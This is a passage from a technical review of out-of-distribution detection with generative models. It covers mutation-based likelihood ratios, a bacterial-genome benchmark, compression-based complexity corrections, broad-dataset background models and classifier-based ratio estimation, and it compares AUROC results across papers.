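3. Train a second model with the same architecture on the corrupted copy. Optionally add weight decay, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, which discourages memorization.
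4. For each new input, subtract the second log-likelihood from the first and flag the input if the result is low.

This takes twice the computing time of a single model. Ren and colleagues report that rates between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well in most of their experiments.

On the hard pairs of data sets, the mutation rate is useful only if it is strictly between 0 and 1. At a rate of 0, the two models learn the same distribution, so the ratio contains only training noise. At a rate of 1, the background is uniform, so the ratio is equivalent to the plain likelihood, which already fails on these pairs.

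Mutating DNA does roughly what the method requires. At a mutation rate of 0.1, a fragment with 70 percent GC-content still has about 68 percent, but a ten-letter motif survives unchanged less than half the time. Images fit the assumption less well. A person can still recognize a shirt after a tenth of its pixels are replaced with random values, and replacing pixels at a rate of 0.3 removes almost a third of the exactly black pixels, the background statistic in question.

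One can work out how much of the background remains in the ratio. Suppose $r(x_d)$ is the probability that an ideal model, given earlier pixels that may be corrupted, assigns to the original value of pixel $d$. The background model's probability for that pixel is then

$$p_{\theta_0}(x_d \mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}) = (1-\mu)\,r(x_d) + \frac{\mu}{256}$$

If the background model has learned the corrupted data almost perfectly, a black pixel surrounded by black adds about $-\log(1-\mu)$ to the log-ratio, because both $r$ and the in-distribution model's probability are close to 1. This is 0.16 nats at $\mu = 0.15$ and 0.36 nats at $\mu = 0.3$. The cancellation is incomplete, but the remainder is small compared with the several nats that an unpredictable pixel can subtract from the plain log-likelihood.

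### Bacteria sorted by date of discovery

To test detectors on a realistic problem, Ren and colleagues built a benchmark from 11,672 bacterial genomes, which they downloaded from a public US database in September 2018. Each class is a genus, the level of classification just above the species. They dated each genus by its earliest discovered genome and split the data at the start of 2011 and the start of 2016:

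| Part of the benchmark | Familiar fragments | Unfamiliar fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 genera, genomes from before 2011 | none |
| Validation | same 10 genera, genomes released 2011–2015 | 60 genera discovered 2011–2015 |
| Test | same 10 genera, genomes released from 2016 | 60 other genera, discovered from 2016 |

The split mimics a laboratory that trains a classifier on all the bacteria known at some date and then receives samples containing bacteria discovered later. Even the test fragments from known genera come from genomes sequenced after the training cutoff, so a detector cannot succeed just by recognizing old genomes. The fragments are 250 letters long, a common length for sequencing machines, and each genus supplies 100,000 of them per part of the split. Old and new genera are mixed together on the bacterial family tree, so the task is much closer to near-OOD detection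 than telling clothes from digits is.

### Results with autoregressive models

Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++ for images and the LSTM for DNA. The table gives their average AUROCs, along with those of an ensemble of 20 classifiers trained on the class labels and a single classifier trained to tell original inputs from mutated ones.

| Familiar / unfamiliar data | Plain likelihood | Ratio, mutation only | Ratio, mutation and weight decay | 20 classifiers | Original-or-mutated classifier |
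|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 | 0.857 | 0.455 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.946 | 0.508 |
| Known / new bacteria | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.695 | 0.635 |

Using the ratio changed the ranking on both image pairs from almost completely reversed to mostly correct. On clothes and digits, the log-ratios clustered around zero for the digits and were mostly positive for the clothes, as the derivation predicts. Among the clothes, unusual items such as striped dresses had the lowest ratios.

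Results vary a lot between runs. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Ren and colleagues give a standard error of 0.042 over ten runs with weight decay, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.13 between single runs. Training the two models only once could therefore give a result well below the average of 0.93. On Fashion-MNIST, weight decay raised the average slightly, but its bigger benefit was to cut the standard error from 0.031 to 0.001.

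The gain on bacteria is smaller but more convincing, since the test resembles the intended use and the ratio beat every other method in the comparison. The ratio is still far from reliable, because a threshold that classifies 80 percent of one group correctly misclassifies 47 percent of the other. Genera genetically farther from the training genera were easier to detect, with a correlation of 0.57 between distance and AUROC. For *Lelliottia*, one of the closest, the ratio scored only 0.535, while the classifier ensemble scored 0.866.

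Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a perfectly trained original-or-mutated classifier ranks all inputs exactly as the ratio of the two true densities does. Yet on clothes and digits the classifier scored 0.455 and the ratio 0.994. The difference must arise because real networks fall short of this ideal, particularly on images unlike any in either training set. Ren and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns only features that reveal mutations, while a density model has to learn more fundamental ones. If so, the ratio's success depends on the particular density model, and the theory of likelihood ratios does not guarantee that it will carry over to another.

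### Re-runs with flows and VAEs

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) compared the ratio with their own method in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They fixed the mutation rate at 0.15, the middle of the recommended range, and used Glow flows for color images and VAEs for grayscale ones. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) also used VAEs and Glow in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, but tuned the mutation rate and weight decay. Some of their AUROCs are below.

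| Model and training set | OOD data | Plain likelihood | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.064 | Morningstar and colleagues |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | – | 0.479 | Choi and colleagues |
| VAE, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.081 | 0.050 | Choi and colleagues |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.819 | Morningstar and colleagues |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.931 | 0.503 | Morningstar and colleagues |
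| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.161 | 0.844 | Choi and colleagues |
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | 0.999 | 0.624 | Choi and colleagues |
| VAE, MNIST | Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 0.228 | Morningstar and colleagues |

None of these models detects SVHN when trained on CIFAR-10. In several other comparisons, the likelihood ratio made a working detector fail. Morningstar and colleagues found that the ratio ranked last of five methods when they averaged results over all their tests, and that the plain likelihood did considerably better.

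They give two explanations. The first is that the ratio, like the plain likelihood, does not measure whether an input's score is typical of the training data, so inputs with abnormally high likelihoods can go undetected. That is true, but it applies equally to PixelCNN++, with which the ratio did detect SVHN. They also speculate that VAEs may not separate the likelihood into background and semantic parts as autoregressive models do, and suggest that the method might work better with a different model.

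With Glow, the ratio's AUROC was within 0.001 of the plain likelihood's on all eight OOD sets that Morningstar and colleagues paired with CIFAR-10, so subtracting the background score barely changed the ranking. This can happen if the background model gives nearly the same log-likelihood to every image, or if its log-likelihood rises and falls with the in-distribution model's but by much less. In either case, the two models scored the background differently, so it could not cancel. The cause may be the same as with the wide Gaussian background in the earlier example, because random pixel values widen the distribution that the background flow has to learn. However, Morningstar and colleagues did not examine the background scores separately.

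The VAE result on noise is the strangest. A background model trained on noisy digits should describe pure noise better than a model trained on clean digits, so noise should be the easiest case for the ratio. Instead, the AUROC was 0.228, which means the ratio usually ranked noise as more in-distribution than digits. Choi and colleagues measured 1.000 on noise with their own VAEs, trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The low figure may therefore be due to the VAEs that Morningstar and colleagues used, which compressed each image to a two-number code. However, Morningstar and colleagues also tried longer codes and report that the competing methods then did substantially worse. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, had independently found that many OOD scores designed for other density models fail on VAEs.

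The original results are also sensitive to details of PixelCNN++. Ren and colleagues found that rescaling pixel values to between −1 and 1 lowered the AUROC on clothes and digits from 0.994 to 0.936. Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) report in *Shaken, and Stirred* that the ratio did not perform well with their simpler version of the architecture. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran the original code with the original settings and got a result on SVHN that differed significantly from the published 0.931. In their experiments, the ratio and the equivalent classifier performed about equally, and both did poorly compared with methods that use class labels.

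### Different corruptions catch different images

Choi and colleagues compared random replacement with three kinds of blurring as ways to corrupt images. They trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CelebA faces, whose brightness they varied in steps from 0.2 to 1.8 times the original. None of the four corruptions systematically changes brightness, so varying it is a fair test of whether the ratio cancels a simple background property.

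The darkest and brightest faces were each detected well when the background model was trained with one corruption and almost always missed with the other. With random replacement at a rate of 0.2, the AUROC rose with brightness, from 0.010 for the darkest faces to 0.333 at normal brightness and 0.870 for the brightest. With a Gaussian blur, it fell from 0.941 for the darkest faces to 0.458 at normal brightness and 0.004 for the brightest.

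A similar reversal appeared between data sets. For SVHN, a background model trained on blurred photographs raised the AUROC to 0.947, while one trained on randomly mutated photographs reached 0.050. For MNIST digits, the first model gave 0.117 and the second 0.825. Choi and colleagues conclude that generated outliers cannot represent all OOD images, and therefore propose a score that uses no corrupted data. Any background model contains a guess about what anomalies look like. Here the guess is the type of corruption, and the detector works on images that the guess happens to suit.

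Mixing several corruptions might cover more cases, as mixing two backgrounds did in the Gaussian example. Choi and colleagues tested each corruption separately, so their experiments do not show whether it would.

### How to choose the mutation rate

Familiar data alone give no direct way to choose the mutation rate and weight-decay strength. The likelihood of held-out familiar images measures how well a model fits them, but the background model is supposed to fit them imperfectly. Ren and colleagues therefore picked the settings that worked best on an OOD set different from the one in the final test. For Fashion-MNIST, this set was NotMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces. For CIFAR-10, it was grayscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and for DNA, it was the 60 genera discovered between 2011 and 2015.

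They describe the tuning as easy, but their NotMNIST results suggest that it isn't. Each entry is the AUROC for detecting letters with a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST.

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Mutation rate 0.1 | Mutation rate 0.2 | Mutation rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.358 | 0.426 | 0.795 |
| 10 | 0.433 | 0.432 | 0.489 |
| 100 | 0.414 | 0.777 | 0.798 |

Six of the nine settings are worse than guessing. The best rate is 0.3, outside the range that Ren and colleagues generally recommend, and the rate of 0.15 that Morningstar and colleagues used in their re-run is in the weaker half of this table. A fixed rate is a fair test of the method without tuning, but the published 0.994 came from tuning the rate. Poor tuning cannot explain all the failures. Choi and colleagues chose their settings by the AUROC on MNIST itself, yet their Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.002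 on MNIST.

When no OOD data are available, Ren and colleagues propose simulating them by mutating 2 percent of the pixels in familiar images. On Fashion-MNIST, this favored a background model with a mutation rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 100. The resulting detector scored 0.958 on MNIST digits but only 0.414 on the letters in the table above, which means it tends to rank unfamiliar letters as more familiar than Fashion-MNIST images. A user with only the simulated data would have had no warning of this failure.

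The choice of corruption rate can also matter within the recommended range. For Choi and colleagues' VAE trained on CIFAR-10, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the AUROC on MNIST from 0.317 to 0.825. On SVHN, the same change made almost no difference, and even a rate of 0.3 gave an AUROC of only 0.071. Someone who tuned the rate on MNIST would have chosen 0.2 and failed to detect nearly all the SVHN images.

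Tuning therefore introduces information about OOD inputs into a method that trains without any. How much this helps depends on how closely the tuning data resemble the inputs the detector will later receive. The DNA benchmark is favorable because genera discovered before 2016 are a sensible stand-in for genera discovered afterward. The AUROC of the chosen setting fell only from 0.775 in validation to 0.755 in the test. Simulated outliers also worked on this benchmark. Ren and colleagues set their mutation rate to 10 percent because genomes of bacteria in the same family are on average about 90 percent identical, and tuning on the simulated outliers selected the same settings as tuning on the real new genera.

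No comparable figure exists for photographs, and the user has to decide what counts as background. Valdenegro-Toro describes this as the part of the problem the ratio leaves unsolved, since the user must first discover the background statistics of the data and then train a model of them. Bomatter and colleagues also object that a suitable background model is not always easy to build and that it requires extra computation.

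## Compressors and broad data sets as the background

Training the background model on corrupted data requires choosing the corruption again for each training set. A lossless image compressor, such as PNG, or a density model trained on a very broad collection of photographs can instead serve as the background for every training set. Either should cancel whatever gives an image a high likelihood under any model, which the evidence suggests is mainly the image's simplicity.

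### Likelihood follows simplicity

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues tested how an image's complexity affects its likelihood. They took images of random noise and replaced each square block of pixels with its average color. They varied the block width from 1 pixel, which leaves the noise unchanged, to 32 pixels, which turns the whole image into one flat color. The likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as the blocks grew. None of these images looks like a CIFAR-10 photograph, so resemblance to the training data cannot explain the trend.

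Serrà and colleagues needed a measure of complexity for real images. The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the image. No algorithm can compute it, but the size of a losslessly compressed file gives an upper bound. They compressed images from 12 data sets with PNG, JPEG2000 and the newer format FLIF. The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for Glow and PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10, and weaker, between −0.75 and −0.78, for models trained on Fashion-MNIST.

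The 12 data sets include flat colors and pure noise, and such extremes strengthen a correlation. But Bomatter and colleagues also found a strong relation between PNG size and likelihood within a single data set, the CIFAR-10 test images. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same bias for held-out images in rectified-flow models, a kind of flow-matching model.

File size alone reproduces the well-known failure of likelihoods to detect SVHN images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, flagging images with large PNG files gives an AUROC of 0.077 against SVHN, close to the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood. The two scores differ more on other data, such as photographs of traffic signs, where file size gives 0.356 and the likelihood gives 0.609. The likelihood therefore contains some information beyond complexity.

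### Models that agree on the ranking

If likelihood mostly measures simplicity, that would explain why the training set had so little effect on the rankings that Dauncey and colleagues compared. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images. The rank correlation between the likelihoods of any two of these models exceeded 0.96. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, it was 0.85.

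A much cruder model gives a similar ranking. Schirrmeister and colleagues computed the difference between each pixel and the average of its 3 by 3 neighborhood, estimated how often each difference occurs, and added up the resulting log-probabilities over the image. This sum had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihoods. The correlation was above 0.95 for small Glow models that received only separate patches of 8 by 8 pixels, although neither they nor the cruder model can recognize an object that fills the frame.

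They also separated texture from content using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). An image that combines the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another shows mostly the objects in the second. But its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the first photograph, and below 0.05 with that of the second.

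Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace this behavior to the layers of the flows. Glow and its predecessor RealNVP consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, leaves one part $x_a$ unchanged, and shifts and scales the other:

$$y_b = \left(x_b + t(x_a)\right) \odot e^{s(x_a)}$$

Here $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication, and a neural network computes $s$ and $t$ from $x_a$. The layer adds the sum of the values of $s$ to the log-likelihood, so training favors a large $s$. But a large $s$ also magnifies what is left of $x_b$ after the shift, and the Gaussian term penalizes large codes. A large $s$ therefore raises the likelihood overall only where $-t(x_a)$ predicts $x_b$ closely, so an image gets a high likelihood when half of its pixels are easy to predict from the other half.

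In the usual design, the two halves alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so copying a pixel's neighbors predicts it well. A RealNVP flow trained only on images of clothes predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well, and $s$ was largest in backgrounds and other patches of one color.

Splitting the image into top and bottom halves did not force the flow to learn about objects either. The first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. Kirichenko and colleagues made both shortcuts harder to use by narrowing the network that computes $s$ and $t$. The flow trained on Fashion-MNIST then gave clothes higher likelihoods than digits, but the one trained on CelebA still gave house numbers slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

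The model's architecture strongly affects detection. Schirrmeister and colleagues built a Glow variant with fully connected layers, which treat neighboring pixels no differently from distant ones. It was a much worse density model of Fashion-MNIST than the standard Glow, with 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but it detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.15 for the standard version.

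### A file format as the background model

Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by subtracting the compressed size from the model's own bits per dimension. If $|C(x)|$ is the length in bits of the compressed image and $D$ the number of its values, the score is

$$S(x) = \text{BPD}(x) - L(x), \qquad L(x) = \frac{|C(x)|}{D}$$

High values are suspicious. The method has no settings apart from the choice of compressor, and it needs no second network.

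The score is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that gives short files to some images must give long files to others, just as a density that is high in one place must be low elsewhere. One can therefore treat $b(x) = 2^{-|C(x)|}$ as the probability that the compressor assigns to the image, and the score becomes

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{D}\log_2 \frac{b(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

Serrà and colleagues describe the compressor as a universal model, which handles all images moderately well but isn't specialized for any kind of content. A flat-colored image takes few bits to encode under both the compressor and the trained model, and pure noise takes many under both, so neither should stand out for its complexity alone. Only images similar to the training data should take far fewer bits under the trained model than under the compressor. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) similarly treats compressed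 size as an approximation of Kolmogorov complexity, and notes that statisticians had already used compressors in hypothesis tests.

With Glow as the density model, FLIF as the compressor and CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN, from 0.001 to 1.000 on MNIST and from 0.621 to 0.863 on CelebA. The gains with PixelCNN++ were mostly smaller, and its AUROC on TinyImageNet, a varied collection of photographs, fell from 0.642 to 0.589.

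Serrà and colleagues found no large differences between compressors except in a few isolated cases. Those cases include the standard hard pairs, though:

| Familiar / OOD data, Glow | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |

JPEG2000 is the best choice for detecting house numbers but no better than guessing for digits. A user without OOD data could not know this in advance. FLIF does well on all three pairs and usually makes the smallest files, which fits Serrà and colleagues' suggestion that better compressors give better scores.

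They also suggest that larger models help, since the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.765 to 0.783 to 0.950 as they enlarged the Glow model. They label all three as PNG results, but elsewhere they give 0.950 as the FLIF result for the largest model and 0.787 as its PNG result. If 0.950 is mislabeled, the PNG results rose only from 0.765 to 0.787, so model size made little difference on this pair.

### Re-runs on test images

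Schirrmeister and colleagues object that the original evaluation used training images as the in-distribution data, which Serrà and colleagues confirmed to them in writing. A model usually fits its training images slightly better than new ones, so training images are easier to tell apart from OOD images than the new in-distribution images a detector would meet in use. The effect appears in the original results, where Glow with FLIF reached an AUROC of 0.618, instead of the correct 0.5, when CIFAR-10 test images replaced the OOD data.

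Schirrmeister and colleagues re-implemented the method with PNG and evaluated it on test images. Bomatter and colleagues did the same with a flow-matching model.

| Model | Familiar / OOD data | Plain likelihood | PNG-corrected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.126 | 0.823 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
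| Flow matching | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| Glow | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | Schirrmeister and colleagues |
| Flow matching | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| Flow matching | CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| Flow matching | CelebA / SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | Bomatter and colleagues |

The results on CIFAR-10 against SVHN are well below 0.950, mostly because of the compressor. The objection about training images is correct but has little effect on this result, since the original PNG figure for Glow was 0.787, only 0.033 above the re-run.

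The damage to pairs that worked before is more serious, and the original evaluation could not reveal it because it covered only models trained on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. *Resultant* (2024) explains it by comparing averages. With $P$ for the familiar data and $Q$ for the unfamiliar data, subtracting the compressed size changes the gap in average score by

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L(x)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[L(x)]$$

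This is positive when the familiar images are more complex, as with CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It is negative when they are simpler, and the correction then removes an advantage that the plain likelihood had. *Resultant* instead proposes a method that also penalizes images more complex than the average training image.

Going by the averages, the correction should have helped in the last row of the table, because house numbers compress better than faces. It may have failed because the AUROC depends on the spread of the scores as well as the gap between the averages. Complexity causes much of the spread, so subtracting it can leave two narrow groups that overlap less than before but are still in the wrong order.

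Schirrmeister and colleagues blame the mismatch between Glow and PNG, which exploit the smoothness of images in different ways. The condition on KL divergences requires the trained model to save more bits over PNG on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. A neural network may save many bits over PNG on any detailed photograph, even if it was trained only on house numbers. The claim in *What makes an image realistic?* that the likelihood problem "virtually disappears" with this correction therefore holds for only some of the pairs.

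### Complexity corrections for diffusion models

A diffusion model allows a different correction, because its training loss is a sum over noise levels. At each level, the model takes an image with some noise added and predicts the noise. With little noise, this is easy for a simple image and hard for a detailed one, whether or not the image resembles the training data. With a lot of noise, only the overall shape remains visible, so the prediction should depend more on what the model learned from the training data.

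Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, therefore use the low-noise part of the loss as the background. Let $\mathcal{L}^{<k}$ be the average loss over noise levels below $k$, and $\mathcal{L}^{<T}$ the average over all $T$ levels. Their complexity-corrected likelihood ratio is

$$\mathrm{CCLR} = \mathcal{L}^{<k} - \mathcal{L}^{<T}$$

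A loss is roughly a negative log-likelihood, so this difference corresponds to the full model's log-likelihood minus the background's. Low values suggest that the input is out-of-distribution. To estimate the difference, the method passes 100 copies of the image through the model at noise levels spread over the whole range, and repeats this $T/k$ times to collect enough samples for the low-noise average.

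On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.784 with the full loss, 0.985 with $k$ at half the range, and 1.000 with every smaller $k$ tested. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose from 0.941 to between 0.947 and 0.964.

The second improvement is small because the baseline AUROC is already 0.941, which is oddly high. Kamkari and colleagues measured 0.064 for the likelihood of a diffusion model on the same pair. Goodier and Campbell use a modified loss that gives more weight to high noise levels, which may already correct part of the bias. But their plots show a higher average loss for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN at every noise level. A detector that flags high losses should then score below 0.5, so 0.941 makes sense only if the baseline flags low losses. Goodier and Campbell also give no AUROCs for the reverse pairs, where the PNG correction made detection worse.

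*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* divides by the JPEG file size instead of subtracting it. The method is meant to find images that a rectified-flow model has memorized, so it provides no evidence on OOD detection, but it also has to separate complexity from the signal of interest.

### A background trained on a broad collection

Instead of a compressor, Schirrmeister and colleagues use a second density model trained on a million random pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. They think of image data sets as a hierarchy, in which CIFAR-10 is a special case of natural images and pictures of airplanes are a special case of CIFAR-10. A model of the broad set should therefore learn what all photographs share. The procedure has three steps:

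1. Train a model on the broad collection. This model can serve as the background for any later training set of photographs.
2. Copy the model and continue training the copy on the familiar data.
3. For each new input, subtract the first model's log-likelihood from the copy's and flag low values.

With Glow for both models, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.939, slightly above the 0.931 that Ren and colleagues had reported for a background of mutated images. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, where the PNG correction had hurt detection, the AUROC was 1.000. The average over nine pairs of data sets was 0.857, compared with 0.730 for the PNG correction and 0.613 for the plain likelihood. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a near-OOD pair, the AUROC was only 0.668.

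When CIFAR-10 is the familiar set, the likelihood ratio depends on a small difference in compression. The broad Glow model needs 3.41 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 images, and the copy trained further on CIFAR-10 needs 3.36. Over an image's 3,072 values, the difference is about 150 bits out of more than 10,000. For SVHN, further training lowers the figure from 2.34 to 2.06 bits per dimension, or about 860 bits per image. This larger difference helps explain why SVHN is so much easier to use as the familiar set.

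The ratio still depends on an image's overall color, which is a weakness. Among 120,000 Tiny Images, the CIFAR-10 model's plain likelihood was highest for flat colors, while the ratio was highest for simple, often blue images. Some of these showed birds and airplanes, which are CIFAR-10 classes.

Schirrmeister and colleagues also ran tests on brain scans from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which can record the same tissue in several modes. They treated one mode as familiar and three others as OOD. The plain likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.533. Dividing it by the Tiny Images model's likelihood raised the AUROC to 0.683, although that model had learned from everyday pictures. A background model trained on scans of all four modes reached 0.783, but its training data included the three modes it was supposed to help detect.

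Finding a suitable broad collection has become harder. 80 Million Tiny Images was withdrawn by its creators after other researchers exposed offensive pictures in it. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead used nearly nine million OpenImages pictures, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. In their experience, a good substitute is large, varied and made up mainly of natural images, with no easily detected technical detail that separates it from the familiar data.

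### Why the two models should match

The 150-bit savings are small enough that other differences between the two models can outweigh them. Schirrmeister and colleagues tested every combination of Glow and PixelCNN++ as the in-distribution model and the Tiny Images background model. The table lists the in-distribution model first.

| Familiar / OOD data | Glow, Glow | Glow, PixelCNN++ | PixelCNN++, Glow | PixelCNN++, PixelCNN++ |
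|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.939 | 0.166 | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN (scenes) | 0.892 | 0.168 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.874 | 0.183 | 0.913 | 0.900 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With a Glow numerator and a PixelCNN++ background, the detector goes back to ranking most pairs in the wrong order. To see why, write $m_G$ for the Glow model of the familiar data, and $b_G$ and $b_P$ for the two backgrounds. Then

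$$\log \frac{m_G(x)}{b_P(x)} = \log \frac{m_G(x)}{b_G(x)} + \log \frac{b_G(x)}{b_P(x)}$$

The first term on the right is the matched ratio. The second compares two architectures trained on the same broad data, so it contains no information about the familiar set. PixelCNN++ encodes CIFAR images in far fewer bits than Glow does, but the difference is smaller on SVHN. The second term therefore lowers the scores of the familiar CIFAR images most.

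In the opposite combination, the same difference has the opposite sign and raises the scores of CIFAR images. This is probably why PixelCNN++ over Glow works about as well as two matched models, and slightly better on these three pairs. Whether a mismatch helps or hurts depends on which images the stronger architecture favors, and a user can't check this before the data arrive.

Starting both models from the same weights makes them match even more closely. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, a model that started as a copy of the Tiny Images model was about 6 percent better at detection than one trained on CIFAR-100 for twice the usual time.

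### Putting the ratio into the training loss

Since the broad images are available during training, the in-distribution model can also learn from them directly. Schirrmeister and colleagues add a term to its loss, which they call the outlier loss. For a broad image $x$, with $m$ for the in-distribution model and $b$ for the background model, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(x) = -\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log b(x) - \log m(x)}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

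A two-class classifier normally computes a number called a logit and uses $\sigma$ to turn it into a probability. Here the logit for the answer "this image comes from the broad set" is the log-ratio divided by a constant $T$. The loss is large when $m$ gives a broad image a higher likelihood than $b$ does, so training lowers the likelihood that $m$ gives such images. Schirrmeister and colleagues set $T$ to 1,000 and the weight $\lambda$ to 6,000. Log-ratios of images easily reach hundreds of nats, and without such a large $T$, $\sigma$ would turn these into values of almost exactly 0 or 1.

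The AUROCs below are for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD data | Plain likelihood, normal training | Ratio, normal training | Plain likelihood, outlier loss | Ratio, outlier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.986 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.892 | 0.949 | 0.941 |

After this training, Bishop's rule works without any division, and on LSUN it does slightly better than the ratio. The comparison with the broad data is now made during training instead of in the score. Kirichenko and colleagues had found something similar when they trained flows to raise the likelihood of one data set and lower that of another. The flows learned to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and clothes from digits, whichever data set in the pair was given the higher likelihood. Flows can therefore tell these images apart, but ordinary training does not optimize for it.

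The drawback is that $m$ no longer estimates the density of the familiar data. An ideal model would give true outliers a likelihood of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Such values occurred in training, and Schirrmeister and colleagues had to drop the affected images from the training batches.

### Classifiers that estimate the same ratio

If the log-ratio can serve as a classifier's logit, a classifier's logit can also serve as the log-ratio, and the two density models become unnecessary. Train a network $h(x)$ to output the probability that $x$ is familiar, using equal numbers of familiar images with density $p$ and broad images with density $b$. At each point, the average of the usual loss is proportional to

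$$-p(x)\log h(x) - b(x)\log\left(1-h(x)\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $h(x)$ to zero gives

$$h(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+b(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)} = \log\frac{p(x)}{b(x)}$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that an optimal classifier between in-distribution and background data is equivalent to the likelihood ratio of the two distributions, for any background. They conclude that classifiers, being easier to train, are a simpler alternative to pairs of density models. Unequal numbers of training examples from the two sets only add a constant to the classifier's logit.

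The choice of background then decides what the classifier learns. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers to separate CIFAR-10 from three different backgrounds and tested them on CelebA faces and SVHN house numbers:

| Background for the classifier | CelebA | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.351 | 0.712 |
| CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of pixels mutated | 0.485 | 0.551 |
| OpenImages | 0.959 | 0.964 |

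In theory, the classifier trained against uniform noise ranks images exactly as the density of CIFAR-10 does. It detected noise perfectly, but it ranked other images quite differently from PixelCNN++, which scored 0.071 on SVHN. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that uniform noise almost never produces anything like a real image, so neither kind of training controls what the model does with real images, and its results on them are partly accidental. A broad collection of images provides training examples that are likely to resemble the test images.

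Schirrmeister and colleagues ran a similar check with Tiny Images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, their classifier reached 0.93 on both SVHN and LSUN. It did about as well as the ratio of two Glow models on SVHN and better on LSUN, but the Glow models with the outlier loss beat both on SVHN. The density models seem to add little once a good broad data set is available.

*Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies the idea to single pixels. A classifier estimates the ratio from the feature vector a network computes for each pixel, so the detector can mark an unfamiliar object in an otherwise familiar picture. A set of auxiliary outliers represents the unfamiliar objects.

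The best-known use of such outliers is outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019. It starts from an ordinary classifier with $K$ familiar classes, such as the ten in CIFAR-10, and trains it to give all $K$ classes equal probability on outlier images. The detector then flags images for which the highest class probability is low. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive what a perfectly trained network of this kind would compute. With $r(x)$ for the probability that $x$ is familiar, its score is

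$$r(x)\left[\max_y p(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{K}\right] + \frac{1}{K}$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of class $y$ for a familiar image. The score is high only if the image looks familiar and its class is clear.

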